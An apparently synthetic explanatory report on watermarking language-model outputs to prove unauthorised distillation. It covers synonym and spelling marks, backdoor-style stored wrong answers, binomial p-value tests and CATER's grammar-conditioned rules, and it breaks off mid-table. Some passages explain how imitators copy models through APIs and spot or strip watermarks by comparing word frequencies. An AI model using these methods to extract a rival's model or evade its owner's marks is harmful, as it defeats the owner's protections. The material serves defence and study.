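# Watermarking Model Outputs to Prove Copying: Synonym Substitution and Statistical Tests on Text and Code

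## Copying a model through its outputs, and what a watermark is meant to prove

An output watermark is a secret statistical bias in what a language model writes. A company that sells access to a model can create one by favouring certain words over near-synonyms, such as "outstanding" over "great", according to a rule that only the company knows. Ordinary customers should not notice the bias. But if a rival trains its own model on the answers, that model may pick up the same bias, and the company can test for it.

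In this report, the owner is the company that runs the original model and watermarks its answers. An imitator is anyone who trains a model on those answers without permission. The owner's model is the teacher, and the imitator's model is the student. A suspect is a model that the owner tests for signs of copying.

Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called imitation training or distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions, and accuses three other laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, using more than 16 million exchanges. Unauthorised distillation is usually called model extraction. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on ChatGPT's outputs, but a model's owner can do little to enforce such a term without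 showing that someone broke it.

The owner wants to show that somebody trained the student model on the owner's answers. Similar behaviour is weak evidence of this, because two models trained on the same web pages will often answer alike. Agreement with a secret rule is much better evidence, because an independent model could match the rule only by chance.

### What a paid API gives away

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes the text so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product over its tokens, each one depending on those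 before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose that after "The food was" a model gives a 20% probability to "great", 15% to "excellent" and 3% to "outstanding". Any of them makes a sensible sentence, so the model's owner can watermark the text by secretly deciding which acceptable tokens to prefer.

Customers reach such a model through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns an answer. They have black-box access, meaning they see only the answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of copying in a set-up where the imitator cannot see the teacher's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), internal states or token probabilities. With open-weight access, by contrast, anyone can download the model, run it and inspect every probability.

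An imitator can copy a model using only its answers to prompts. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure formally. The imitator writes prompts x₁ to x_N, records the teacher model's answers M(x₁) to M(x_N), and adjusts a student model M′ to minimize the total discrepancy between M′(xᵢ) and M(xᵢ). For text, this usually means raising the probability that the student gives to each token of the recorded answer. The procedure doesn't separate the teacher's knowledge from its phrasing, so the student learns both, and the watermark depends on this.

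In an early experiment, withholding a model's probabilities gave little protection against copying. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied classifiers built on BERT, an early Google language model. They spent about $62 on queries to copy a system that labels sentences as positive or negative. The original was right 93.1% of the time and the copy 91.4%. When the API returned only labels, the copy still reached 91.3%. The most expensive attack cost about $500. These prices don't carry over to modern chatbots, because the models were small and returned only labels or probabilities, but anyone who sells a model's useful answers is still selling training data.

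### From marked answers to a test

*Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the scheme's four steps for translation, summarising and image captions.

First the owner marks the model's answers. In this version, it lists groups of common, interchangeable words, and a secret function, determined by a key, picks a favourite from each group. Whenever the model produces any word in a group, the API sends the favourite. The owner must do this for every customer, because it cannot tell in advance which of them is an imitator.

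Next the imitator collects the answers and trains a model on them. *ModelShield* (Pang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) says that imitators generally fine-tune an existing open model, which means training it further on the new data. The base model already has its own patterns of word choice, and the watermarked answers have to shift them.

The owner then sends ordinary prompts to the suspect model and collects its outputs. This requires access to the model, and Krishna and colleagues note that the method is useless against an imitator who keeps their model private.

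Finally, the owner finds every word in the suspect's text that belongs to one of the chosen groups and calculates the hit rate, which is the share of those words that are their group's favourite. A high hit rate is suspicious, but judging how suspicious requires a statistical comparison with the rate expected from an innocent model.

Detecting copying depends heavily on how much access the owner has to the suspect model. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) compares open-weight and black-box access to students fine-tuned on a mixture of marked and unmarked instructions. With open weights, the test gave p-values below 1 in 100,000 even when no more than 5% of the instructions came from the marked teacher and the owner didn't know which prompts the imitator had used. Reaching the same level with black-box access required a larger share of marked instructions.

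### Null hypothesis, p-value and false positives

Imagine somebody accused of using a loaded coin. You toss it 20 times and get 15 heads. Is it loaded?

If a coin lands heads 15 times in 20 tosses, a test of whether it is biased starts by assuming that it is fair. This assumption is the null hypothesis. A fair coin would give 15 or more heads about 2.1% of the time. That figure is the p-value, the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A small p-value means that either the assumption is wrong or something unusual has happened.

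For a watermark, the null hypothesis is that the suspect's word choices do not depend on the owner's key. Each markable position is a toss and each favourite is a head. If the suspect's text has n such positions and k hits, and an innocent model hits with probability p, the chance of k or more hits is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. He and colleagues calculate this tail and the opposite one, for k or fewer hits, and double the smaller, so that a suspiciously low count would show up as well. That turns the 2.1% above into 4.1%.

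The same hit rate is much stronger evidence in a longer text. The chance of at least three-quarters heads is 2.1% in 20 tosses, about 0.1% in 40, and about 3 in 10 million in 100. Having more substitutes per word also strengthens the evidence. p falls from 1/2 with one substitute to 1/3 with two, and 15 or more hits out of 20 would then occur by chance less than twice in 10,000 trials.

The owner must also choose a p-value threshold for accusing a model of being a copy. If it accuses every model whose p-value is below 0.05, it will accuse about 5% of innocent models (the false-positive rate). Pang and colleagues, who use Student's t-test (a comparison of averages), set the threshold at exactly 0.05. That may be adequate for an experiment with a handful of models, but it is a poor basis for an accusation. Suppose an owner screens 1,000 models and 10 of them are copies. Around 50 innocent models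 will have p-values below 0.05, so even if the test catches all 10 copies, most of the accused models will be innocent. A p-value of 0.05 therefore does not mean a 95% chance that the suspect is a copy, although people often read it that way.

The p-value calculation assumes that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, but real models favor some words over others. A model trained mostly on British newspapers will write "colour" every time, regardless of the watermark key, so 20 appearances of "colour" are closer to one toss than to 20. The accuracy of the p-value therefore depends on how well the owner can predict the word choices of models that didn't copy theirs.

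### Marks in weights, and stored wrong answers

Owners had other kinds of watermark before this one, and they fail against imitation for instructive reasons.

A weight mark is a message in the model's parameters. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first one. During training, the researchers added a penalty that adjusted the weights of one layer until multiplying them by a secret matrix produced the owner's string of ones and zeros. Embedding a 256-bit message in an image classifier did not raise its error rate (7.97% with the mark, 8.04% without). The mark was still present after the researchers pruned 65% of the parameters.

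Such a mark works well against someone who steals the file. However, the owner needs the suspect's weights to read it, and a student model has its own weights, which were not trained with the penalty. *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking* (2023) gives this mismatch as a reason extraction is hard to guard against. An output watermark, by contrast, can fail against someone who steals the weights. Xu and colleagues observe that if the owner adds the mark during generation, the thief can run the model without that step and produce unmarked output.

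A backdoor is closer to what the owner needs. The owner chooses a set of inputs, called the trigger set, to which the model gives deliberately wrong answers. An unrelated model would be unlikely to make the same mistakes. Early versions added the errors while the owner trained its model, which does not help when the imitator trains the copy. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds them at the API. The system computes a random-looking number from each query and a secret key, and the API returns a wrong label if the number falls below a cutoff, which happens for fewer than 0.5% of queries. The same query gets the same wrong label whoever sends it, so repeating a query does not reveal that its label is wrong. An imitator who trains on the answers also trains on the errors, and the owner can later send those queries to the suspected copy and check whether it returns the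 same wrong labels.

Student models do repeat the false answers. Krishna and colleagues falsified 0.1% of answers in the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A student trained for three passes over the data repeated 52.8% of the false answers, and after ten passes it repeated 87.2%. A student of the unmarked API gave those answers 2.8% of the time. Agreement by chance can also be extremely unlikely. With 256 possible labels and 70 stored errors, Szyller and colleagues calculate that a model that isn't a copy has less than a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of being identified as one, even if the test allows disagreement on 80% of the errors.

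Any customer might be the imitator, so the owner has to keep every customer's falsified answers and the queries that produced them. If 0.1% of answers are falsified, an API that has answered a billion queries has a million errors to store. The main objection from He and colleagues is that the owner must store these errors and then replay them against each suspect, which takes computing time and, since the suspect is probably a paid service too, money for every query. An owner who already suspects a particular customer can replay just that customer's errors, but otherwise the search is long. Honest customers also receive wrong answers. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) notes that the share of errors therefore has to be as small as possible while still large enough for reliable detection.

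An output watermark removes most of this burden. The owner stores a key, and any text the suspect produces can serve as evidence, whatever the prompt. He and colleagues ran their tests on 200 inputs per task. However, if every customer's outputs follow the same word rule, the watermark can connect the student to the teacher but cannot identify who did the copying. DAWN gives each customer a different trigger set, so a match also identifies the account that collected the data.

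### Requirements that pull against each other

A usable watermark must preserve the quality of the answers, stay hidden from the imitator, carry over to a model trained on those answers, and be absent from models that weren't trained on them. Pang and colleagues list most of these as separate properties. In practice, improving one tends to weaken another.

A strong watermark makes the text worse. In one experiment by He and colleagues, the watermark replaced "great" with "outstanding", and the student summarised a news story with the phrase "a outstanding deal of individual variability". This is excellent evidence of copying, because hardly any model that wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs would write it. But it is also bad English, and a customer who sees it in the teacher's answers will wonder what is going on. An imitator will notice it too, and can change the words back before training.

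The owner can hide the rule better by making it depend on the surrounding words, so that no single word stands out. But then the student model sees each case less often and is less likely to learn it. Xuanli He and colleagues also tried an older kind of watermark, computed from runs of words, and could not detect it in their student models once the runs were three words long.

It is still partly unclear whether a student learns a given mark at all. Pang and colleagues state that watermarks designed to identify machine-written text are ineffective during imitation training, while *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* reports strong traces of marked text in students. In a broader comparison by Liu and colleagues, the signals did not consistently survive training, and one of the three marking methods often left nothing to detect. But each student was trained on only 1,000 answers,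 while the largest known campaigns involved millions of exchanges, so the result probably understates what a heavily trained student would inherit.

A stricter p-value threshold protects innocent models better, but it also requires more evidence of copying. If a student model has learned the watermark faintly, it might pick the favoured word 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The owner would then typically need roughly 70 markable positions to get a p-value below 0.05, and about 560 to get one below one in a million. The owner can pay for more queries to the suspect model, if the suspect's operator allows them, or mark its own answers more heavily and risk more awkward phrases such as "an outstanding deal of variability".

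## 2011 to 2021: From marking machine translations to synonym substitution

In the early 2000s, long before anyone sold access to a language model, computer scientists were marking text with synonyms to protect documents from copying. A news agency could search the web for sentences from its own articles, but the search would miss a sentence if someone had changed a few words.

Topkara, Topkara and Atallah (2006), in *The Hiding Virtues of Ambiguity*, built a program that hid a short message in an article. The program used a secret key to assign a 1 or a 0 to each word in part of the vocabulary, giving synonyms opposite values where possible. To write a 1, it went to the next suitable word and, if that word was a 0, replaced it with a synonym that was a 1. Anyone with the key could read the message by looking up each word in turn, without the original article.

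The synonyms came from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary that groups English words by meaning. When several synonyms fit, the program chose the most ambiguous one. It replaced the verb "impact" with "touch", which has fifteen senses, rather than "affect", which has five. This made the message harder to remove, because a thief would have to use software to replace words in bulk, and software is poor at identifying which sense the writer meant. In "he went without water and food for 3 days", it could change "went" to "survived" or "died", since both are synonyms of some sense of "go".

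A message of this kind would probably not survive imitation training. Topkara and colleagues assumed that the owner would encrypt the message first, so its 1s and 0s would look random. The program would then choose a word that stands for 1 about as often as its synonym that stands for 0, so a student model trained on many such articles would have little consistent preference to learn. The student also generates new text, so it would not repeat the words in the order that encodes the message.

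### Google's marked translations

In 2011 Google had a different reason to mark text. It wanted to recognise its own translations and leave them out of the data used to train its translation systems. Those systems learned from pairs of web pages in two languages, and free translation tools were adding many machine translations to the web. A system that trained on these translations would learn the mistakes of earlier systems, possibly including its own. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, searched a collection of these paired pages for the code of translation plug-ins. Among pages paired with English ones, plug-ins had produced 50.6% of the Tagalog text, 44.5% of the Hindi and 41.9% of the Galician.

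*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) found that machine translation still makes up a large share of all web text in languages with little online material.

Translation systems of the time could produce a ranked list of candidate translations for each sentence, and Venugopal and colleagues kept 100. They applied a secret hash function to each candidate. A hash function turns a text into a string of bits (1s and 0s) that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Ordinary sentences should give about as many 1s as 0s. To mark its output, the system returned the candidate whose string had the largest share of 1s.

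Even a small choice of candidates creates a usable bias. If the hash gives 8 bits per sentence, a single candidate will have four 1s on average, but the one with more 1s out of two will have about 4.8, or 60%. The French documents in the experiments averaged 30 sentences, or 240 bits, so about 144 bits would be 1s. An unmarked document would have at least that many only about 0.1% of the time.

To test for the mark, Venugopal and colleagues pooled the bits of a whole document, counted the 1s and calculated the probability of getting at least as many if each bit were a fair coin toss (a binomial distribution with p = 0.5). They treated a document as their own if this p-value was below 0.05. That threshold is reasonable for filtering training data, because a false positive only means throwing away a good document.

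Choosing a translation for its bits can mean sending a worse translation. The researchers therefore scored each candidate on both counts:

score = λ · gain − (1 − λ) · loss

Here the gain is how much the candidate strengthens the mark, the loss is how much worse the translation system rates it than its first choice, and λ sets the balance between them. They measured the damage in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. When they accepted a drop of 0.2 points, the test recognised 85% of marked French text. Taking the better-marked of the top two candidates, without the formula, raised recall (the share of marked text recognised) to almost 90% but lowered BLEU by about 0.4 points. For Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, recall was above 90% with a 0.2-point drop.

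When whole sentences are hashed, a website editor who changes one word gives the sentence an entirely new string of bits. Venugopal and colleagues therefore also tried hashing every run of three, four or five words and joining the results. A 20-word sentence contains 51 such runs, and changing a word in the middle alters only 12 of them. This method is more robust to edits, but it lowered French recall from 85% to 77% at the same loss of quality.

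### Why single words gave false positives

Hashing each word separately should be even more robust, because an edit would affect only the edited word's bits. But when Venugopal and colleagues tried this on unmarked French documents, the test flagged far more of them as watermarked than the chosen threshold allowed.

The test can flag unmarked text because a few words make up much of any text, and a hash function gives a word the same bits every time. In a French document of 1,000 words, with one bit per word, the ten most common words might make up a quarter of the text in equal shares. If the hash gives a 1 to seven of those ten, they contribute 175 ones instead of the expected 125. The document then has about 550 ones instead of the expected 500, and its p-value is below 0.001 although nobody marked it. A random hash gives a 1 to seven or more of ten words about 17% of the time. The same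 words are common in every French document, so the error recurs across the language.

Runs of three to five words mostly avoid this problem because few of them occur often. Hashing all runs of one to five words, which includes single words again, brought the false positives back. The test flagged the following shares of unmarked text, against an expected 5%.

| Language | Whole sentences | Runs of 3 to 5 words |
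|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| French | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| Turkish | 5.5% | 6.2% |

Another French test with runs of three to five words gave 4.7%, so these figures are somewhat unstable. Venugopal and colleagues weighted errors by document length, so a few long documents can move the result. Still, the rates are near 5%, and they dropped the single-word version afterward.

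### From filtering data to catching imitators

Nine years later, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) showed that a commercial translation system could be copied cheaply. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, they sent English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and trained their own models on the German translations. On a standard news test, each copy scored within 0.6 BLEU points of the original. They estimated that the training data for English to German could cost as little as $10.

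Wallace and colleagues tried to prevent copying by having the owner return alternative translations that would push an imitator's training in the wrong direction. This made the copies worse, but it also made the owner's translations worse and slower. A watermark lets the owner prove copying afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

Google's method was designed to test text that came directly from the marked system, which would contain the bias unless somebody had edited it out. An owner who suspects copying has to test text written by the student model instead, and will find the bias only if the student learned it in training.

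In 2021, Xuanli He and colleagues introduced a lexical watermark, the first watermark designed to catch imitators of text-generation APIs. Its rule is much simpler than hashing whole sentences. It marks individual words, so the same word preference can appear many times in a student model's training data.

### How the 2021 method chooses words

In the synonym version, He and colleagues proceeded as follows:

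1. They labelled every word in the English training text with its part of speech and ranked the adjectives from most to least frequent. They avoided nouns and verbs, whose plurals and tenses make clean replacement harder.
2. Starting with the commonest adjective, they looked up its synonyms in WordNet and took the last M of them as substitutes. If an adjective had fewer than M synonyms, they skipped it. They continued until they had enough adjectives.
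3. They put each adjective and its M substitutes in a list, numbered from 0 to M. A secret hash function turned the list into an integer I, and the remainder when I is divided by M + 1 gave the number of the favourite.
4. Whenever the teacher wrote the adjective, the API sent the favourite in its place.

With M = 1, for example, the list might contain "great" as word 0 and "outstanding" as word 1. If the hash is odd, the remainder is 1, and the API replaces "great" in the teacher's output with "outstanding". If the hash is even, "great" is the favourite and the API leaves it unchanged.

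The method takes the last synonyms to get the least used ones. An ordinary model seldom writes "outstanding" for "great", so a student model that keeps doing so stands out. But the rarer synonyms are also the most likely to sound wrong.

The other version of the mark uses American and British spelling. The hash chooses a spelling for each word separately, so the API might always write "colour" and always write "center". Each spelling is correct, and over a large text the two systems appear about equally often. The watermark is the particular mixture of spellings. It doesn't change the meaning of the text, but it is easy to remove. *CATER* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with the same lead authors, points out that an imitator need only convert all the text to one spelling system.

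He and colleagues keep the word lists and the hash function secret, and suggest that the owner can change the rules periodically. That would limit the damage if somebody discovered them. But a student model trained on answers from before and after a change would learn conflicting preferences, making the watermark harder to detect.

### Hit rate and p-value

If a suspect's answers contain n listed words (the adjectives and their substitutes) and k of them are favourites, the hit rate is k/n. Since each list has M + 1 words, He and colleagues assume that an innocent model uses the favourite with probability p = 1/(M + 1). With that value in the binomial formula for coin tosses, their two-sided test gives

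p-value = 2 · min[P(X ≥ k), P(X ≤ k)].

Suppose the owner uses one substitute per adjective (M = 1) and finds 40 listed words in the suspect's answers, 33 of them favourites, for a hit rate of 82.5%. An innocent model should behave like a fair coin and give about 20 hits. Of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible sequences of 40 coin tosses, 23,242,039 have at least 33 heads, a probability of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Doubling this gives a p-value of about 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, or roughly 1 in 24,000.

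If each adjective had two substitutes, an innocent model would produce only about 13 hits on average, and the p-value for the same 33 hits would fall to about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Because the test is two-sided, a suspect with only 7 hits out of 40 would also get a p-value of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. Its word choice would be unusual, but avoiding the owner's preferred words is little evidence of having learned them. The owner therefore has to check the hit rate as well as the p-value.

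The calculation also depends on p, which He and colleagues set to 1/(M + 1) on the grounds that the hash is random, although real models do not use "great" and "outstanding" equally often.

### What the students learned

He and colleagues tested the method on translation, summarization and image captioning. For training, they used 4.5 million pairs of German and English sentences from WMT14, 287,000 news articles from CNN/DM and 567,000 image-captioning examples from MSCOCO. For each task, they trained a student entirely on marked answers and tested it on 200 items. The student had the same architecture as the teacher and used the same dataset, which makes copying easier than it would be for most real imitators.

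For comparison, they also trained students on text marked by the Google method, with hashes of single words, word pairs, three-word runs, and whole sentences. Each table entry gives the hit rate (for the hashed marks, the share of 1s), the p-value, and the change in the student's quality score compared with a student trained on unmarked answers. The quality scores, BLEU for translation, ROUGE-L for summaries and SPICE for captions, all measure agreement with human-written references.

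| Mark | Translation | Summaries | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, M = 1 | 0.87; below 10⁻⁴; −0.1 | 0.81; no usable p-value; −0.8 | 1.00; below 10⁻¹²; −0.1 |
| Synonyms, M = 2 | 0.92; below 10⁻⁸; −0.2 | 0.91; below 10⁻¹²; −0.4 | 1.00; below 10⁻¹⁴; −0.2 |
| US and UK spelling | 1.00; below 10⁻⁴; −0.5 | 1.00; below 10⁻⁴; −0.2 | 1.00; below 10⁻³; 0.0 |
| Hashed single words | 0.65; below 10⁻⁴; −0.7 | 0.63; below 10⁻⁴; −0.9 | 0.61; below 10⁻³; −0.3 |
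| Hashed runs of three words | 0.54; above 0.1; −0.3 | 0.53; above 0.1; −0.1 | 0.53; above 0.1; −0.1 |

He et al. report a p-value above 10⁻⁹ for summaries with one synonym, apparently a misprint for below 10⁻⁹. Student models trained on unmarked answers had p-values above 0.1 on every task.

The students learned the word choices. In the caption task, the student used the favourite every time, with either one or two substitutes. Even the lowest hit rate for synonyms, 0.81, is far above the test's expected rate of 0.5 for a model that did not copy.

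These strong results come from few words. A hit rate of 1.00 with a p-value just below 10⁻³ means that the 200 captions contained only about 11 to 14 words with two spellings. For translation, a hit rate of 0.87 and a p-value just below 10⁻⁴ correspond to about 30 listed adjectives in 200 sentences. If several of those were the same adjective, they were not independent, and the true p-value would be larger. An owner testing a real suspect could collect many more answers, but would still want them to contain many different listed words.

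The small number of marked words also helps explain why quality barely changed. If a translation system replaces one word in every six or seven sentences, BLEU can't fall far, however bad the replacement is. Some of the differences are probably noise from training, since summary scores fell more with one substitute than with two. The scores also measure the students' outputs, so they give only indirect evidence of what honest customers would think of the marked answers.

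Using more substitutes strengthened the evidence. In translation, the p-value fell from below 10⁻⁴ with one substitute to below 10⁻⁸ with two, 10⁻¹² with three and 10⁻¹⁵ with four. A longer list lowers the expected rate of chance hits from one in two with a single substitute to one in five with four. He and colleagues stopped at four because the adjectives they used had about four synonyms on average.

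### Harder conditions for the owner

Since most imitators fine-tune an existing model, He and colleagues repeated the synonym experiment by fine-tuning mBART for translation and BART for summaries. The watermarks still appeared in the fine-tuned models' outputs, with p-values below 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹². The BLEU score stayed at 40.4, and ROUGE-L fell by 0.3. Fine-tuning was evidently enough to override the word choices the models had learned earlier, although the translation model was fine-tuned on a large dataset of 4.5 million sentences.

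The imitator may also send prompts unlike the owner's training data. He and colleagues trained a teacher on WMT14 and queried it with 250,000 sentences from IWSLT14, a collection of translated talks, and separately with 2.1 million sentences from legal texts. The students' hit rates were 0.89 and 0.90, close to the 0.92 in the original experiment, and both p-values were below 10⁻⁹. A rule about common adjectives should work across these domains, because such adjectives appear in talks and laws as well as in news.

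Mixing in other data weakens the mark more. An imitator who already has some human translations might use the teacher only to add to them. He et al. simulated this by replacing a random share of the human translations in WMT14 with marked ones. They could still detect the synonym mark when only 10% of the translations came from the teacher, while the single-word hash needed more than 20%. However, 10% of WMT14 is about 450,000 sentences, so the result is weak evidence about an imitator who collects a few thousand answers, even if those answers make up a larger share of the training data.

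He and colleagues re-tested the older marks in the 2022 paper and got similar results. In translation, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰ for the synonym mark and below 10⁻¹³ for the spelling mark. In summarization, both were below 10⁻⁸. The paper shares its first two authors with the 2021 study, so it is not an independent replication, but it shows that the effect appeared in more than one set of training runs.

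### A comparison with a method Google had rejected

He and colleagues report that their marks beat Google's method by up to 12 orders of magnitude in p-value. But the version of Google's method that came closest to theirs hashed single words, and Venugopal and colleagues had abandoned it because it flagged too much innocent text. A p-value below 10⁻⁴ from that test may therefore overstate the evidence of copying. In this experiment the unmarked students scored close to 50%, so the hash probably had no large bias, but an owner could not count on that with another key or language.

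The versions that Google considered reliable did worse for a different reason. Students trained on text marked by whole sentences or by runs of three words had hit rates of only 0.53 to 0.55 and p-values above 0.1. A student rarely sees any particular run of three words, and the hash of one run doesn't help predict the hash of another. These features made the mark statistically well behaved, but they left students no general pattern to learn.

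He and colleagues got around this by going back to single words. The Google test counts the bits of every word, so its result depends on how often the text uses "the" or "of". The synonym test counts only choices within a group of words with similar meanings, so its result can depend on which word for "great" the suspect uses and not on how often the text uses one.

Word marks are also easier to see than hash-based marks. He and colleagues give a sample translation by a student model trained on text marked with the single-word hash. It has 83 1s and 79 0s, and a fair coin would give at least that many heads about 41% of the time. A longer summary has 373 1s and 329 0s, and at least that many 1s would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Without the hash function, a reader can't tell either text from an ordinary one. But anyone can see an "outstanding" where most writers would put "great",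 and He and colleagues expect that this would help to persuade a judge.

### When a synonym is the wrong word

The visibility of the mark is also its main weakness. The student that wrote "a outstanding deal of individual variability" had learned to replace "great" even in "a great deal of", which means "much" and allows no synonym for "great". The article is also wrong, because the replacement rule doesn't change "a" to "an".

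A less obvious case comes from translating a German sentence about the big plan, drawn up after the war, to unite Europe. The student model trained on unmarked answers wrote "the great post-war plan", and the one trained on marked answers wrote "the outstanding post-war plan". The second translation is good English, but it praises the plan, while the German word refers only to its size. BLEU counts this as one changed word.

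The 2006 program avoided this problem because Topkara et al. tested it on texts in which people had already labelled the sense of each word, so it could look for synonyms of the right sense. For other documents, they suggested that the program could prompt the author. An API that has to answer customers within seconds can't wait for people to label words or answer prompts. He et al. checked only that a word was an adjective, which doesn't distinguish the senses of "great" in "a great plan" and "a great deal".

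Later researchers concentrated on this fault. In *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023) note that synonym methods that ignore context can damage a text's meaning and quality, and describe newer methods that use a language model to propose words that fit the sentence. In *Safeguarding text generation API's intellectual property through meaning-preserving lexical watermarks*, Zhu, Li, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) argue that failing to account for words with several meanings lowers the quality of the text and makes the marks easy to find by looking for errors. Their method chooses a substitute according to what the word means in its sentence.

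Synonym marks have since spread from model outputs to datasets. *LexiMark* (2025) presents a way for the owner of a text collection to check whether somebody trained a language model on it. The method replaces the least common words in a text with still rarer synonyms, keeping the original word if no synonym is suitable. One version hides the word from BERT and uses BERT's guesses from the rest of the sentence as candidates, which should exclude most ill-fitting replacements like "a outstanding deal".

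A fixed substitution rule is still vulnerable even with better synonyms. Pang and colleagues warn that an imitator can weaken such a watermark by editing the text before training on it. Always choosing the same synonym also changes word frequencies, and the 2022 paper by He and colleagues showed that an imitator could use those frequencies to find the marked words.

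## 2022 and 2023: Hiding the word-choice rules from the imitator

Anyone can detect a fixed substitution rule by counting words. In a later test by Pang and colleagues, such a rule made ChatGPT write about "novel seasons of TV shows" instead of new ones. An imitator can learn little from one odd phrase, but if the API always replaces "new" with "novel", the change becomes clear in the word counts over thousands of answers.

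In 2022, He and colleagues tried this attack on their own fixed rule. An imitator can't see the teacher's training data, so they used 5 million random sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the ordinary text. They listed the 100 most common words in the marked text and the 100 most common in the ordinary text, then divided each word's frequency in the ordinary text by its frequency in the marked text.

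Suppose ordinary text contains "new" 1,200 times and "novel" 40 times per million words. Marked text would contain "novel" about 1,240 times, so the ratio of its ordinary frequency to its marked frequency would be 0.03, while the ratio for "new" would be enormous. In the experiment, the replaced words and their substitutes had the most extreme ratios on the list. Before training, an imitator who finds a pair can change the words back or pick one of the two at random each time.

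### Choosing the synonym by its grammar

The 2022 method, CATER, makes the choice of synonym depend on the grammar around it. For example, the API might use "area" after a pronoun such as "their" and "region" after a determiner such as "the". Both words can stay about as common as before, and the watermark is the pattern of which word appears in which grammatical context.

To choose the rules, He and colleagues first count how often ordinary text uses each word w in each grammatical context c, written P(w | c), and how common each context is, P(c). P̂(w | c) is the same frequency after marking. It is always 0 or 1, because the API uses only one word of the group in a given context. The best set of rules minimises

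D(Σ P̂(w | c)P(c), Σ P(w | c)P(c)) − (α/|C|) · Σ D(P̂(w | c), P(w | c)),

where the sums run over all contexts, |C| is the number of contexts, D is the squared distance between two sets of frequencies, and α is a weight of 0.01. The first part measures how much marking changes the words' overall frequencies, which an imitator could notice. The second measures how much it changes their frequencies within each context. The owner wants that change to be large, so the formula subtracts it.

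Suppose a model uses "region" and "area" equally often, and half of these uses follow a pronoun and half follow a determiner. A fixed rule that always chose "area" would raise the overall share of "area" from 50% to 100% and lower that of "region" from 50% to zero, so the first part would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Under the conditional rule, both words keep their 50% share, so the first part is 0. The second part is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 under both rules, because both leave only one word in each context. Subtracting the second part from the first gives 0.495 for the fixed rule and −0.005 for the conditional one.

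When He and colleagues dropped the second part of the formula, the marked students' p-values stayed above 0.01, much like those of unmarked students. The rules then probably tended to pick words the model already preferred in each context, so a student that followed them would look like any other model.

For the experiments, they started with the 200 most common words in the training text, looked up synonyms in WordNet, and used a second program to discard pairs with dissimilar meanings. They kept 50 pairs, then narrowed these to the ten whose overall frequencies changed least. Marked words made up about 4 in every 1,000 words. When they repeated the frequency comparison, the marked words no longer stood out.

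Some of the replacements are good English, such as "with the aid of modern technology" for "with the help of modern technology", but others are not. One rule changed "we share responsibility in that region" to "we share obligation in that region". CATER uses the grammar of a sentence but not its meaning, so it has the same main fault as the older method.

### How many rules an imitator would have to consider

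An imitator who knows how CATER works could look for contexts in which the API uses only one word of a pair. Xuanli He and colleagues argue that this search fails because too many contexts show the same pattern without any rule behind it. They assume the imitator knows the algorithm, the word pairs and the grammatical features, and lacks only the list of rules in use.

Let |F| be the number of values a feature can take (36 for their part-of-speech tags) and K the number of neighbouring words that a rule examines. There are then |F|ᴷ possible contexts. The imitator has collected N occurrences of the paired words. Theorem 3.1 states that if |F|ᴷ is greater than N, the number t of contexts with at most m occurrences satisfies

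t ≥ |F|ᴷ − N/(m + 1).

The proof is by counting. Every other context occurs at least m + 1 times, so there can be at most N/(m + 1) of them.

Three neighbouring words give 36³ = 46,656 contexts. If the imitator has 10,000 occurrences, at most 5,000 contexts can have two or more, so at least 41,656 have one or none. Collecting 10,000 occurrences at 4 per 1,000 words would take about 2.5 million words of answers.

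Theorem 3.2 gives the probability that m occurrences in one context are all the same word:

I(m) = Σ P(wᵢ | c)ᵐ, summed over the words in the group.

This never increases as m grows. For two equally likely words, it is 1 for one occurrence, 1/2 for two and 1/512 for ten. A context the imitator has seen only once therefore always looks like a rule, and the real rules are hard to pick out among thousands of such contexts. He and colleagues also counted the one-sided contexts in their training data and found far more of them than rules in use.

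The theorems guarantee less protection than they seem to. Theorem 3.1 applies only when there are more contexts than occurrences, but CATER's default setting examines only the preceding word, which gives 36 contexts. An imitator with 10,000 occurrences would have about 278 per context on average. The theorem also counts all contexts equally, although many three-tag combinations are rare in English. A rule leaves evidence in a student's text only if its context is fairly common, and the imitator will have seen the common contexts often.

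The owner can examine more neighbouring words, but the student then learns the rules less well. He and colleagues report these p-values for translation:

| Words the rule examines | Possible contexts | Student's p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The preceding word | 36 | below 10⁻⁷ |
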